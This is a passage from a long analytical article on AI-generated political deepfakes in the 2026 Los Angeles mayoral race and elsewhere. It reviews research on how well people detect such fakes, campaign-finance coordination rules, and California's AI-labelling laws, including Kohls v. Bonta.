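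Hany Farid, who specialises in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the face and voice "hyper-realistic" and doubted that most people would immediately know the video was fake. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading", and it has a small, faint label in the corner identifying it as AI-generated, which Farid missed the first time he watched. He also thought that, even if all the posts were genuine, seeing the candidate read them "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive.

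Other Republicans kept using Talarico's likeness. Ken Paxton, his opponent in the general election, ran a realistic advertisement in which an AI Talarico delivers remarks he had really made about biological sex, God and Christianity, but with some of the wording changed and some of the context removed. Axios reported on another advertisement, from a group called Citizens for Sanity, that shows him in a dress singing a version of "Favorite Things" about transgender children. The song is cruder and perhaps more insulting, but Paxton's advertisement is much more deceptive, because hardly anyone will take the song for a record of events, while a viewer can't easily spot an altered sentence in a plausible speech. Berg had warned about this kind of editing, in which people change officials' words "to change the meaning".

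In Georgia, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, went further by inventing a damaging quote. In its video, an AI version of Senator Jon Ossoff discusses his vote in the 2025 government shutdown and says that people claim it would hurt farmers, "but I wouldn't know. I've only seen a farm on ..." *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (Hurt and Skeet, 2025) classes the advertisement as a lie, as its title indicates. The video meets both definitions of a deepfake. The real vote makes the invented line more believable, and the line is only slightly sillier than things politicians do say.

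Ossoff's campaign later told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes that "misattribute or fabricate words or actions" of opponents to mislead voters. The wording of the newspaper's question seems to imply that not all deepfakes do this.

Cuomo's advertisement against Zohran Mamdani is much closer to the Pratt videos. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that Cuomo drew wide criticism for his AI advertisements featuring Mamdani. In the most notorious, which his campaign posted in October 2025 and quickly deleted, a series of invented criminals endorse Mamdani. Sonoiki's fake endorsements for Bass and the mock Bass advertisement use the same device. New Yorkers objected strongly to the Cuomo video, but probably few of them believed that a real shoplifter had recorded a testimonial.

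The Los Angeles race produced something closer to the Ossoff case after Pratt had left it. In late October, Seedorff (2026) reported in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* that Raman's campaign had filed complaints against a super PAC over an AI voice that impersonated her. Super PACs can spend without limit if they stay independent of the candidates. In December, a month after the runoff, a 23-second recording appeared on an X account devoted to local crime. *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) reports that the voice sounds like the mayor's and makes harmful remarks about immigrants. Bass said it was an AI fake. In a statement published in Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026), she urged people to check the source of such material before sharing it.

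She had called the Pratt videos "absolutely 150% fiction", but viewers could already tell that scenes such as her lightsaber fight with Pratt were invented. The recording was different because she first had to deny that it was real. Audio alone is well suited to deception because it lacks visual signs of fabrication, such as the videos' costumes, burning palace and glossy look.

### How well people recognise AI video

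Experiments give little support to Romero's confidence that most voters can spot an AI video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production 36 silent clips of about ten seconds each, half of them real and half AI-generated. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked before answering. They were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

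Accuracy varied widely by type of clip. Participants identified as AI-generated 79% of the clips made by animating a still picture, but only 43% of those made from a written description. The written-description clips came from Google's Veo 3 and the animated pictures from a different company's model, so the gap may be due to Veo 3 being the better model as well as to the difference in method. Viewers did a little better on written-description clips that looked like film or television, identifying 55%, but there were only two such clips.

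People also doubted real footage, taking about 36% of the real clips for AI and slightly more than half of those showing natural scenery. They called about 57% of the AI clips AI, so they gave that answer a little less than half the time overall. These averages do not support the conclusion by Sarfraz and colleagues that viewers have a general bias towards assuming a video is synthetic. Outside the natural scenery, participants were mostly unsure.

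Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Axios that he worried less about people falling for fakes than about bad actors dismissing real recordings as deepfakes.

Cloned voices seem even harder to detect. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Detection is also harder in ordinary viewing conditions than in a laboratory. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people spot fewer deepfakes on small screens such as phones, and fewer when they agree with what the video shows. Both conditions probably applied to many of Pratt's followers in May.

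Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a video is AI-generated. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) paired each of 21 AI-generated videos, made with tools including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Veo 3, with a human-made video on the same subject. People who overestimated their ability to tell them apart were also more inclined to share the videos. This is an association, so overconfidence may not cause the sharing. People who like to share things may also tend to rate their own judgement highly.

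The experiments don't show that nearly half of the Batman video's viewers were fooled. Participants judged whether AI had made clips of landscapes, historical scenes and everyday life, which is a different question from whether the events in a video happened. A viewer could think the banquet scene had been filmed with lookalikes in a rented hall and still know that Kamala Harris had not drunk vodka from the bottle with the Joker.

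For the Ossoff video, the two questions are nearly the same, because a senator talking is an everyday sight and a viewer who fails to notice the AI has no other reason to doubt that he said it. Poor detection rates are therefore a serious problem for that sort of video and for the cloned voices in the Los Angeles race. They matter little for Curran's costume pieces. They matter somewhat for his film of Bass among the tents, and more than they would have a year earlier, because he used a newer model than those Sarfraz and colleagues tested.

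### What a known fake leaves behind

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who studies how false beliefs spread, told Axios that people who see a public figure doing something bad in a video "might still have negative emotions about them as a result", even when they recognise the scene as synthetic. In the same article, Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that constant vigilance is tiring and that people may end up assuming everything is fake until proven otherwise.

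Clark and Lewandowsky have the best evidence on whether a video still influences people who know it is fake. They made a one-minute hidden-camera video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. In the deepfake version, software had replaced the actor's face with another man's. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" in the middle.

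Anyone who believed the warning had no good reason to think Carter more guilty than the control group did. In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, the control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87. A second experiment, with 275, added people who saw the deepfake without any warning:

| Second experiment | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, with a specific warning | 0.62 |
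| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |

The warning removed most of the video's effect, but a little over a third remained. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a video of a vegan influencer who appears to confess that somebody saw her eating a burger. Viewers who were warned about the deepfake averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who watched a real version without a warning. The experiment had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the 1.04 came from the video.

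The effect appeared even among participants who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports similar results from two further experiments with a faked accusation. A specific warning made people trust the video less but only partly reduced its influence on their judgements of guilt.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a weakness in their study. John Carter does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. When asked whether he was guilty, they may have answered as they would about a character in a detective drama. Voters in Los Angeles, by contrast, had four years of news about Bass to weigh against Curran's videos.

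In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's restrictions on deceptive election media, an expert named Alvarez asserted that deepfakes affect viewers who know they are fake. *Declaration of John W. Ayers* examines that assertion and a related one, that political deepfakes are "sticky" and keep their influence after being debunked. The experiments with John Carter lend Alvarez some support, at least for faked confessions.

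Carter's confession, if genuine, would be evidence of a crime, and the experimenters asked about that crime. The Batman video contains no such evidence about Bass. Curran's banquet scene portrays her as ridiculous and a bit sinister, an impression the guilt ratings did not measure. Clark and Lewandowsky doubted whether reactions to satirical deepfakes, which most earlier studies had used, carry over to serious ones. Likewise, their findings on serious deepfakes may not carry over to satirical ones.

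O'Connor's suggestion is still plausible in Bass's case. Caricature has always worked on people who know it is caricature. A moving, speaking copy of the mayor's face may leave a stronger impression than a drawing of her with the same smeared smile. To test this, researchers would have to show voters both and ask how they felt about her afterwards.

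## What "fan-made" means when a candidate reposts

Murphy also complained that the videos did not officially come from Pratt's campaign and that he could not tell who was paying for them. Within about a day of the Batman video's release, a campaign spokesperson had already told Ede-Osifo that Pratt was not behind it and that "people all over the world are making tribute videos on their own". The spokesperson thought the other candidates were just upset that they had no fan videos of that quality.

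Much of the news coverage then described the videos as the work of fans or supporters. "Fan-made" describes only who made a video. A fan can be paid or can make a video at the campaign's request, and even a video that a stranger made for free can get much of its audience from the candidate's own account, though readers easily take "fan-made" to rule all of this out.

### Who made, paid for, requested and spread the videos

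| Material | Who made it | Who paid | Did the campaign ask for it? | Did Pratt share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman video | Charles Curran | Not disclosed | The campaign denies commissioning it | Yes |
| Mock Bass advertisement | Apparently the campaign | Unknown | Apparently | Yes |
| Short clips of Pratt attacking city leaders | Freelance "clippers" | Presumably the campaign | Yes | Unknown |
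| Advertisement with the Airstream trailer | The campaign | Presumably the campaign | Yes | Yes |

Curran posted the Batman video under his own name, but journalists were still sometimes unclear about who had made which videos. *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* says the campaign did not create the superhero videos, but also describes Pratt as "pulling in a number of content creators" to make videos for his campaign, which could mean he attracted them or recruited them. FiftyPlusOne credited many of the videos to fans but later wrote that Pratt "generated AI videos for his campaign". The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* calls the pilates video, which Damilare Sonoiki made, "Pratt's campaign ad". Voters who thought about it less than these writers probably also mistook fan videos for the campaign's. Meghan Daum, who wanted Pratt to win, predicted that most undecided voters would think the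 videos came directly from the campaign.

The funding is much harder to trace. CBS News noted that Curran had not said who financed the Batman video. He may have had no financier, since X was already paying him for popular posts, or he may equally have had a client who preferred to remain anonymous.

Clients of that sort would have little trouble finding willing makers. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, posed as a consulting firm it had invented and emailed 60 political influencers. It offered them up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate's positions, provided that they hid the payment. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) reports that 21 replied that they were interested and raised no objection to the secrecy, while five declined. The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026)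 counts the 21 as having agreed, which slightly overstates the result, since showing interest in an email is easier than taking the money. But some of those who never replied may not have read the offer. The test doesn't show whether anyone paid Curran, but it makes Murphy's question reasonable, because people watching on a phone can't tell a hired enthusiast from a real one.

The campaign's denials were also narrower than they sounded. TheWrap reported the campaign's position that Pratt had not commissioned the Batman video. To commission a video normally means to order it, usually for a fee. A staff member who sent Curran an idea or reviewed a draft would not have commissioned anything. The Southern California News Group asked the broader question of whether the campaign had coordinated any of the videos with outside creators. The campaign did not answer directly and pointed to an interview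 Pratt had given to CNN, according to the news group's story in the Miami Herald. The campaign could have simply denied coordinating, but its failure to do so is not evidence that it did. Campaigns avoid questions for many reasons, and Curran had been making popular AI films without Pratt's help for months.

In the interview on CNN's *The Story Is with Elex Michaelson* (2026), Michaelson asked Pratt how he decided what to share. Pratt said people tagged him in a huge number of posts every day, and if a post told people to vote for him, "that's a repost". He added, "obviously I could vet things more." He also said he was "excited that anybody is sharing anything that they feel like is positive".

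The account is believable from a candidate with more than a million followers. It is also convenient, because it presents him as someone who shares things without looking at them closely. He seems to have known more than that about some of the videos. According to its description, a podcast episode from the same week, Hot Mics with Billy Bush's *Spencer Pratt & Why His Run For LA Mayor Is Making National Headlines* (2026), covers "the stories behind all the AI videos", including how fast his parody of the theme song from "The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air" came together and "the famous people behind it". The parody was his response to a TMZ report that he often stayed at the Hotel Bel-Air.

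Nobody disputes that Pratt spread the videos. Raman's campaign accused him of "using his platform to promote AI-generated content", a carefully worded criticism that holds regardless of who made or paid for the videos.

### When outside help becomes a contribution

In a Los Angeles mayoral election, the California Fair Political Practices Commission enforces the state's campaign finance law, the Political Reform Act, and the Los Angeles City Ethics Commission enforces the city's own rules. The city's rules limit how much one donor may give a mayoral candidate, and in recent elections that limit has been roughly $2,000.

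If an outsider pays for something that helps a candidate, and does so "at the behest" of that candidate, the payment counts as a contribution to the campaign. Under the Act, this includes spending that the candidate controls, directs, requests or suggests, that the two sides have consulted on, or that the candidate has expressly agreed to in advance. Coordination therefore requires much less than a commission, so the campaign could have told TheWrap the complete truth and still have coordinated with Curran.

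An outsider who has no such contact and pays for a message urging people to vote for a candidate makes an independent expenditure. There is no limit on the amount, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that caps on independent spending violate the First Amendment. The spender still has to report it above certain amounts. Under state law, anyone who makes independent expenditures of $1,000 or more in a year becomes a committee and must file reports.

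Unpaid work falls outside these rules. The law assigns no value to volunteer services, even when a film director spends his evenings on campaign work worth thousands of dollars. A Fair Political Practices Commission regulation applies the same principle online. When individuals produce or share political material on the internet without pay, neither their time nor their use of computers, software and similar services counts as a contribution or an expenditure, even if they are working with the campaign. The exemption no longer applies once somebody pays for the work.

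Regulators adopted exemptions like this in the age of blogs, when one unpaid person at a computer could produce an essay or a crude animation. With a generative video model, the same person can produce a film trailer. The exemption's wording hasn't changed, but it now protects much more valuable help. Rick Klein, the Washington bureau chief of ABC News, told Haskell that supporters who make videos are taking part in a campaign in a new way, one that is "not about donating with your money or even knocking on doors", but campaign finance law treats making videos like knocking on doors.

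A repost does not show that the candidate asked for the video, since the video already existed, but it does show the maker what the candidate likes. Once Pratt had shared the Batman video with his followers, Curran could know without contacting him that he would welcome another. Coordination rules focus on private contact between a campaign and its helpers, but a public repost can convey much of the same information.

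### Three invented cases

Suppose Ana, a television editor, spends a weekend making a one-minute AI video of Pratt as a knight, using her own laptop and a $100 subscription to a video model. She posts it on X, and Pratt reposts it. An advertising agency might have charged $20,000 for the same video, but nobody has made a contribution, because Ana was unpaid and the exemption for internet activity covers her laptop and software.

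If one of Pratt's aides had asked Ana beforehand for a knight video with Raman as the dragon, she and the campaign would have coordinated. The exemption should still cover her if she works unpaid on her own equipment. The request starts to matter when it leads to spending. If Ana hires a voice actor for $3,000 to meet the aide's request for a better dragon, she has probably made a $3,000 contribution, which exceeds the city's limit. If she owns a studio and has her employees make the video during working hours, their wages may count too. Curran owns a studio, so for his videos it would matter who did the work and on whose time.

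In the last case, a donor named Ben pays Ana $10,000 for the video. If Ben had no contact with the campaign about it, and the video or the post urges people to vote for Pratt, he has made an independent expenditure. He may spend any amount but must report it. Curran's post with the Batman video included the words "Vote Spencer Pratt", the kind of plain appeal the definition requires. If Ben first asked Pratt's campaign manager what sort of video would be useful, the $10,000 counts as a contribution and is about five times the legal maximum.

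Someone who saw the knight video on X could not tell whether it was a volunteer's gift or an illegal contribution. A regulator would need to see messages and bank records to find out.

### Complaints and enforcement

A California law passed in 2023 requires content creators to disclose when a campaign has paid them for a political post. Austin (2026), in *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*, reported that Texas was the only other state with such a policy and that California's was hard to enforce. The Fair Political Practices Commission could ask a court to order an influencer to disclose a payment, but that can take months, and Curran posted the Batman video four weeks before the primary. In August 2026, Democratic Assemblymember Marc Berman was proposing to let the commission itself fine creators and committees up to $5,000 per violation.

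The law's most prominent test that year involved Tom Steyer, a billionaire who spent more than $215 million of his own money on a failed run for governor. His campaign paid influencers, many of whom disclosed the payments. Smith, a Los Angeles creator, earned thousands of dollars for two advertisements that carried the notice. He had first looked into Steyer because a trusted friend told him to, and the campaign had paid the friend too. The commission investigated other creators who allegedly did not disclose their payments. It closed the case without fines, according to *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026).

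No complaint or ruling about who financed the Pratt videos has come to light. CBS News reported in May that the commission had received allegations about the misuse of AI in politics but had not issued any formal violations, and that it had asked lawmakers for more money to help identify AI-generated campaign ads. Pratt himself filed a complaint on May 26. According to the Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt files complaint against Karen Bass* (2026), his lawyer accused the mayor of illegal electioneering over a video she had posted, which was real footage.

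The lack of a case doesn't clear anyone. Curran may have been a volunteer in every sense, or his critics may have had nothing to put in a complaint except that he would not say who paid.

### The mock advertisement and the clippers

Pratt posted the mock Bass advertisement a week after his spokesperson's remark about tribute videos. The Washington Examiner took the post as a joke about his own campaign's use of AI videos and named no outside maker. If the campaign produced it, as Washington Monthly believed, its cost was an ordinary campaign expense and the campaign was responsible for every line. In that case, Pratt's explanation to CNN the following week, that fans tagged him and he reposted, would not apply to this video.

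That responsibility affects what a campaign can put in a video. When the Republican Senate committee made an AI version of James Talarico, its staff had to defend it to reporters, and Andrew Cuomo's campaign had to delete its video about Zohran Mamdani. Few mayoral candidates would approve an ad in which the governor makes an obscene joke about a transgender migrant. Pratt could share a fan-made video containing that joke and, if anyone objected, say that he should have vetted it.

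The campaign did ask for the clips that freelancers made of Pratt attacking the city's leaders. NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public, did not mention what the freelancers earned or whose accounts they used. But freelancers usually expect money, and if they were paid to post the clips on their own accounts, California's 2023 law would have required them to disclose the payment. The clips drew much less suspicion than the Batman video because they showed things Pratt had actually said. Yet viewers wondering how much of the online enthusiasm was spontaneous had more reason to ask about the clips.

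### Other politicians and the consultants

Politicians were using strangers' AI videos as free material before Pratt did. In February 2025 Donald Trump posted a video of Gaza rebuilt as a luxury resort, with a giant golden statue of himself. Solo Avital, one of the Los Angeles filmmakers who made it, said that it was satire and that he had not expected the president to post it. The statue was meant as a joke about Trump but looked like a boast on his own account, which shows that a repost can change what a video means as well as how many people see it.

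The Bulwark, which is hostile to Trump, notes that his administration has also shared AI images of him as Superman, the Pope and a Jedi. It argues that such imagery has become a marker of partisan identity on the right. One exception is Gavin Newsom, who is a villain in Curran's videos. In the summer of 2025 his press office began mocking Trump's online posts by imitating them, with capital letters and AI-generated pictures glorifying the governor.

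Professional campaigners are more cautious. FiftyPlusOne reported on a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 59% of consultants said they used AI at work at least weekly, including more than a third who used it daily. Only 15% said generating creative content had been a valuable use. FiftyPlusOne concluded that most were not using AI to create advertisements, though some may have tried it and disliked the results. Sixty-five percent listed deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns.

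The survey also asked whether it would be ethical to produce an advertisement with AI from beginning to end:

| Consultants who called it ethical | Without telling the public | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 20% | 68% |
| Democratic | 11% | 56% |
| Nonpartisan | 6% | 41% |

Republicans were more comfortable with both disclosed and undisclosed AI advertisements, but disclosure made a bigger difference than party did. Even among Republican consultants, only one in five approved of an undisclosed AI advertisement. The Batman video was effectively such an advertisement, though not an official one. Pratt didn't need a consultant's approval because Curran had already made the video and Pratt only had to repost it.

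## Whether the videos had to carry an AI label

Murphy also complained that the videos carried no disclaimer. California law probably didn't require one on the Batman video. The state's AI label law applies only to paid advertisements from campaigns and other committees, and only when a reasonable person could believe the AI material is real. An older rule on deceptive media applies to everyone, including Curran, but exempts satire. It is less clear whether the mock Bass advertisement needed a label, because the campaign apparently made it.

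News reports that spring gave readers different pictures of the law. CBS News described one law, "enacted in 2025", that requires labels on certain AI advertisements. The Miami Herald described two laws, and *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* mentioned another that a federal judge had blocked. Four laws matter here. ("AB" stands for Assembly Bill.)

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status in May 2026 |
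|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2355 (2024) | Committees | An AI label on paid advertisements with realistic AI material | In force |
| The 60-day rule (2019), often called AB 972 | Everyone | No malicious, deceptive media about a candidate without a label; satire exempt | In force |
| AB 2839 (2024) | Everyone | A similar ban lasting 120 days; deceptive satire needed a label | A court had barred enforcement, at least against the people who sued |
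| AB 2655 (2024) | Large online platforms | Removal or labelling of deceptive election content | A court had struck it down and the state had appealed |

### AB 2355, the label law

Newsom signed AB 2355 on September 17, 2024, along with AB 2839 and AB 2655. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024), presented all three as protection against deceptive media in campaigns. AB 2355 is the mildest of the three and the only one that nobody seems to have challenged in court.

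Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024), an advertisement needs a label only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Is a committee behind it?
2. Did that committee create the advertisement, or publish or distribute it before anyone else did?
3. Is it a paid political advertisement?
4. Does it contain AI material of the right kind? Either AI made the material entirely and a reasonable person would wrongly think it authentic, or AI altered real material so much that a reasonable person would come away with a fundamentally different understanding of it.

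The third condition, which is easy to miss in the bill, is that the law covers only paid political advertisements. Bainbridge and Norton (2026), lawyers at the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the law, state this in *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*.

The Miami Herald's summary left out the fourth condition, which made it seem that any AI-generated campaign advertisement needs a label. An early version of the bill came close to requiring this. According to Bainbridge and Norton, one Assembly committee worried that a photograph taken with AI autofocus would need a label, and another then limited the bill to deceptive uses of AI. The final text has no exception for satire, but there is little need for one because few people would think a video of a lightsaber duel between two mayoral candidates was authentic.

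The label must read "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Its size and timing depend on who paid for the ad. If an outside committee had paid for a realistic 99-second online video, the label would have had to appear at the beginning for at least ten seconds, in white Arial on a black band across the bottom third or quarter of the screen. A candidate's own television advertisement needs only four seconds of text.

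The statute is unclear about a candidate's own social media posts. The clause on such posts mentions only the notice of who paid, but it refers to another clause that lets some committees put both that notice and the AI label in their account's header image. A campaign could argue that a line on its profile page was enough, although few people who saw the video in their feed would look there.

The commission can fine a committee up to $5,000 for each violation, or ask a court to order the committee to comply. Leaving out the label is not a crime. Cropping, resizing, colour edits and cosmetic adjustments don't count as substantial alteration.

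### The 60-day rule

In 2019, the California Legislature passed the rule that the Miami Herald cited as AB 972. The Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022) only postponed the rule's expiry to January 1, 2027, so the rule was in force during the mayoral race. The 60-day window before the June 2 primary began on April 3. Curran posted the Batman video on May 5 and Pratt posted the mock Bass advertisement on May 13, both within that window.

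FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces the rule as Section 20010 of the state's Elections Code. No agency has to act first. A candidate who appears in a deceptive video can sue whoever distributed it, and must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant:

- distributed the material within the 60 days;
- acted with actual malice, a term from libel law that means knowing something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is;
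- intended to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters;
- used media that was materially deceptive.

Curran would have had trouble with the first three, so his defence would have rested on the last one. He knew that Bass had never presided over a banquet in Joker make-up, and it is hard to think of a benign reason for showing her that way.

Media is materially deceptive under the rule only if it would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and would also give that person a fundamentally different impression from "the unaltered, original version". The Batman video does not meet the first condition. The second suggests that legislators in 2019 had doctored footage in mind, since a fully AI-generated video has no original. A defendant could argue that the rule therefore doesn't cover such videos, though a court might be reluctant to exempt the most complete fakes.

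The rule exempts satire and parody, even when they are deceptive, and doesn't require satirists to add a label. It also protects only candidates on the ballot, so Bass and Raman could have sued over a realistic fake, but Newsom and Harris could not, although Curran gave them some of the most damaging lines.

Someone who distributes a deceptive video in the last 60 days can avoid liability by displaying the words "This video has been manipulated" for its entire length, in letters at least as large as any others on the screen. AB 2355 uses different wording, so a campaign that made a realistic AI video of its opponent would have to put two labels on it to be safe under both laws.

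### The Harris parody and *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative who makes political videos with AI, released a mock presidential campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. A cloned version of her voice called her the ultimate "diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title, but Elon Musk reposted the video to his much larger following without that word. Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in such an advertisement "should be illegal", and two months later he signed the three bills.

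Kohls sued the day Newsom signed them. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X later also sued, and the court combined the cases as *Kohls v. Bonta*, after the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

AB 2839 was the law that most directly threatened Kohls. It barred anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing a deceptive portrayal of a candidate in the 120 days before an election, if the portrayal was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The candidate could sue, and so could anyone who received the video. Deceptive satire was legal only if it was labeled as manipulated for purposes of satire or parody.

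Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on October 2, 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502* (2025) quotes his opinion at length. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but thought the law covered far too much speech, because it required no actual harm and almost any effective attack could hurt a candidate's "electoral prospects". He called posts on YouTube, Facebook and X "the newspaper advertisements and political cartoons of today". He reasoned that people with a real injury could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and that everyone else could answer a video with more speech.

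He also objected to requiring a label on satire. The law required lettering as large as the largest text elsewhere in the video, and he found that a label of that size would fill the whole screen in Kohls's case and many others. The state would also be forcing satirists to deliver an unwanted message. He wrote, however, that sufficiently narrow labelling requirements might be constitutional.

Mendez made the injunction permanent on August 29, 2025. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that AB 2839 discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker". Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that no less restrictive law would achieve its purpose. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reported that California could not show this.

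Mendez's judgment was narrower than the headlines suggested. It barred enforcement only against the named plaintiffs, according to legislative staff in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 686* (2026) and to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's own lawyers. Curran and Pratt were not plaintiffs, so AB 2839 may still have applied to them in May 2026. The law would have made little difference to the Batman video, because all of its requirements, including the label for satire, covered only content that a reasonable person would think authentic.

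AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other content, failed for a different reason. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. The state then agreed not to enforce it against any online service.

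California appealed the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, filed its brief in March 2026, and eleven outside briefs supported the challengers. Sources disagree on whether California also appealed the AB 2839 ruling. Bainbridge and Norton, the commission's lawyers, wrote in April that it had not, in *Prenotice Discussion, Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* (2026), while the Senate committee's staff wrote in June that an appeal was pending. Bainbridge and Norton are probably right. Both laws were at issue in one district court case, and the appeal that Cahill describes concerns AB 2655, so the Senate staff may have confused the two laws.

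The 60-day rule was not part of the case, and the Senate staff saw no reason to think it was at risk. It is safer than AB 2839 because it exempts satire and only the candidate can sue. But its label must meet the same size requirement that Mendez found burdensome, so someone who distributed a deceptive video that was not satire could raise the same objection.

### Four acts under the law

| Act | AI label under AB 2355 in May 2026? | Breach of the 60-day rule? |
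|---|---|---|
| Curran posts the Batman video | Almost certainly not | No |
| Pratt reposts it | No | No |
| Pratt posts the mock Bass advertisement | Unclear if his campaign made it; otherwise no | Probably not |
| The campaign posts a realistic AI video of Bass saying invented words | Yes, if it paid for the video | Yes, unless it is satire or carries the rule's own label |

AB 2355 applied to Curran only if he was a committee, which an individual can become by spending enough on a race, and nobody has shown that he was. If a committee had secretly hired him, it would have had to consider whether the video needed a label, but it could have argued that no reasonable person would mistake the banquet for a real event. The secret payment would have been a more serious legal problem than the missing label.

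The word "originally" in AB 2355 excludes Pratt's repost of the Batman video, because Curran had already published the video and, as far as anyone knows, Pratt's campaign had not created it. The 60-day rule has no such limit and covers anyone who distributes deceptive media. Reposting a video to a large following is distribution in the ordinary sense, but the Batman video isn't deceptive enough for the rule to apply.

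Pratt would also have had a defence under Section 230, which protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly defamatory article was immune from a libel suit over it. A candidate who reposts another person's deepfake could make the same argument, though it would not cover anything he added himself.

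The mock Bass advertisement is the hardest of the four to assess. If an outsider made it and took no money from a committee, AB 2355 did not apply. If the campaign made it, a committee was behind it, and any software or outside help the campaign bought would probably make it a paid advertisement. The label requirement would then depend on whether a reasonable person would wrongly think the video authentic. The mother running through the park with a toddler looks like an actress in an ordinary political advertisement. Viewers know that such people are often actors, so it is unclear what they would be wrong about if AI had generated her. They might be wrong about who made the advertisement, but AB 2355 concerns the authenticity of the pictures and sound, and other rules cover who paid.

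Bass would have been unlikely to win a lawsuit over the video under the 60-day rule. She appears only in the last image, embracing Fidel Castro, who died in 2016.

Suppose Pratt's campaign had paid for a clip in which an AI version of Bass stands at a lectern and calmly says she ignored a warning about the fire. A reasonable person could easily believe it. The clip would have needed both the AB 2355 label and the 60-day rule's label. Without the second, Bass could have asked a court to stop the clip and award damages. No such clip appeared during the primary. The AI imitation of Raman's voice that her campaign complained about in late October was much closer to this example.

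Curran's film of Bass walking past the fire and the tents is harder to classify than the banquet video. Matt Lesenyie, the political scientist who called it "shot like a satire", would not say that disclosure laws applied to it. He told the Southern California News Group, in the Miami Herald's story, that new technology had pushed people past familiar limits and that "the law's not there yet". The satire exception probably covers the video, but Curran would have had to persuade a judge of that if someone had taken him to court, and neither Bass nor anyone else appears to have done so.

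### Is reposting a loophole?

Wendy Carrillo, the former Assembly member who wrote AB 2355, told the news group that the state should close a gap in her law. A campaign can't publish its own realistic AI advertisement without a label, but it can share the same advertisement unlabeled if a supporter made it. She argued that if members of the public can easily make videos and give them to a campaign, somebody can also tell them about the legal consequences. "It just requires a disclaimer," she said. Carrillo supported Bass for mayor.

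The same story quotes Chris Micheli, a veteran Sacramento lobbyist, who had not followed the race closely and was speaking generally. He said an individual's speech is harder to regulate than a candidate's or a campaign's, because courts are very strict about any law that might infringe someone's right to argue about politics. *Kohls v. Bonta* supports him. Kohls was an individual, and the part of AB 2839 that required him to label his video was one of the parts Mendez objected to most.

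Carrillo and Micheli might still agree on some reforms. Carrillo talks about informing the people who make the videos, but a labeling duty on them would face Micheli's objection. The Legislature could instead require candidates to label realistic AI videos they share with followers during a campaign. Candidates already have to report their campaign finances and identify their advertisements, and adding one sentence to a post takes little effort. A court might accept that requirement, although a candidate could still invoke Section 230, and the state would have to explain why it was regulating unpaid posts.

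AB 2355's failure to cover reposts does not explain why the Batman video had no label. Even if the law had covered them in May, Pratt could have answered that nobody would mistake the video for a record of events. Covering reposts would matter more for Curran's film of Bass among the fires and tents, or for a supporter's version of the invented lectern clip, which a campaign could now share without the AB 2355 label.

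### The commission's new rule

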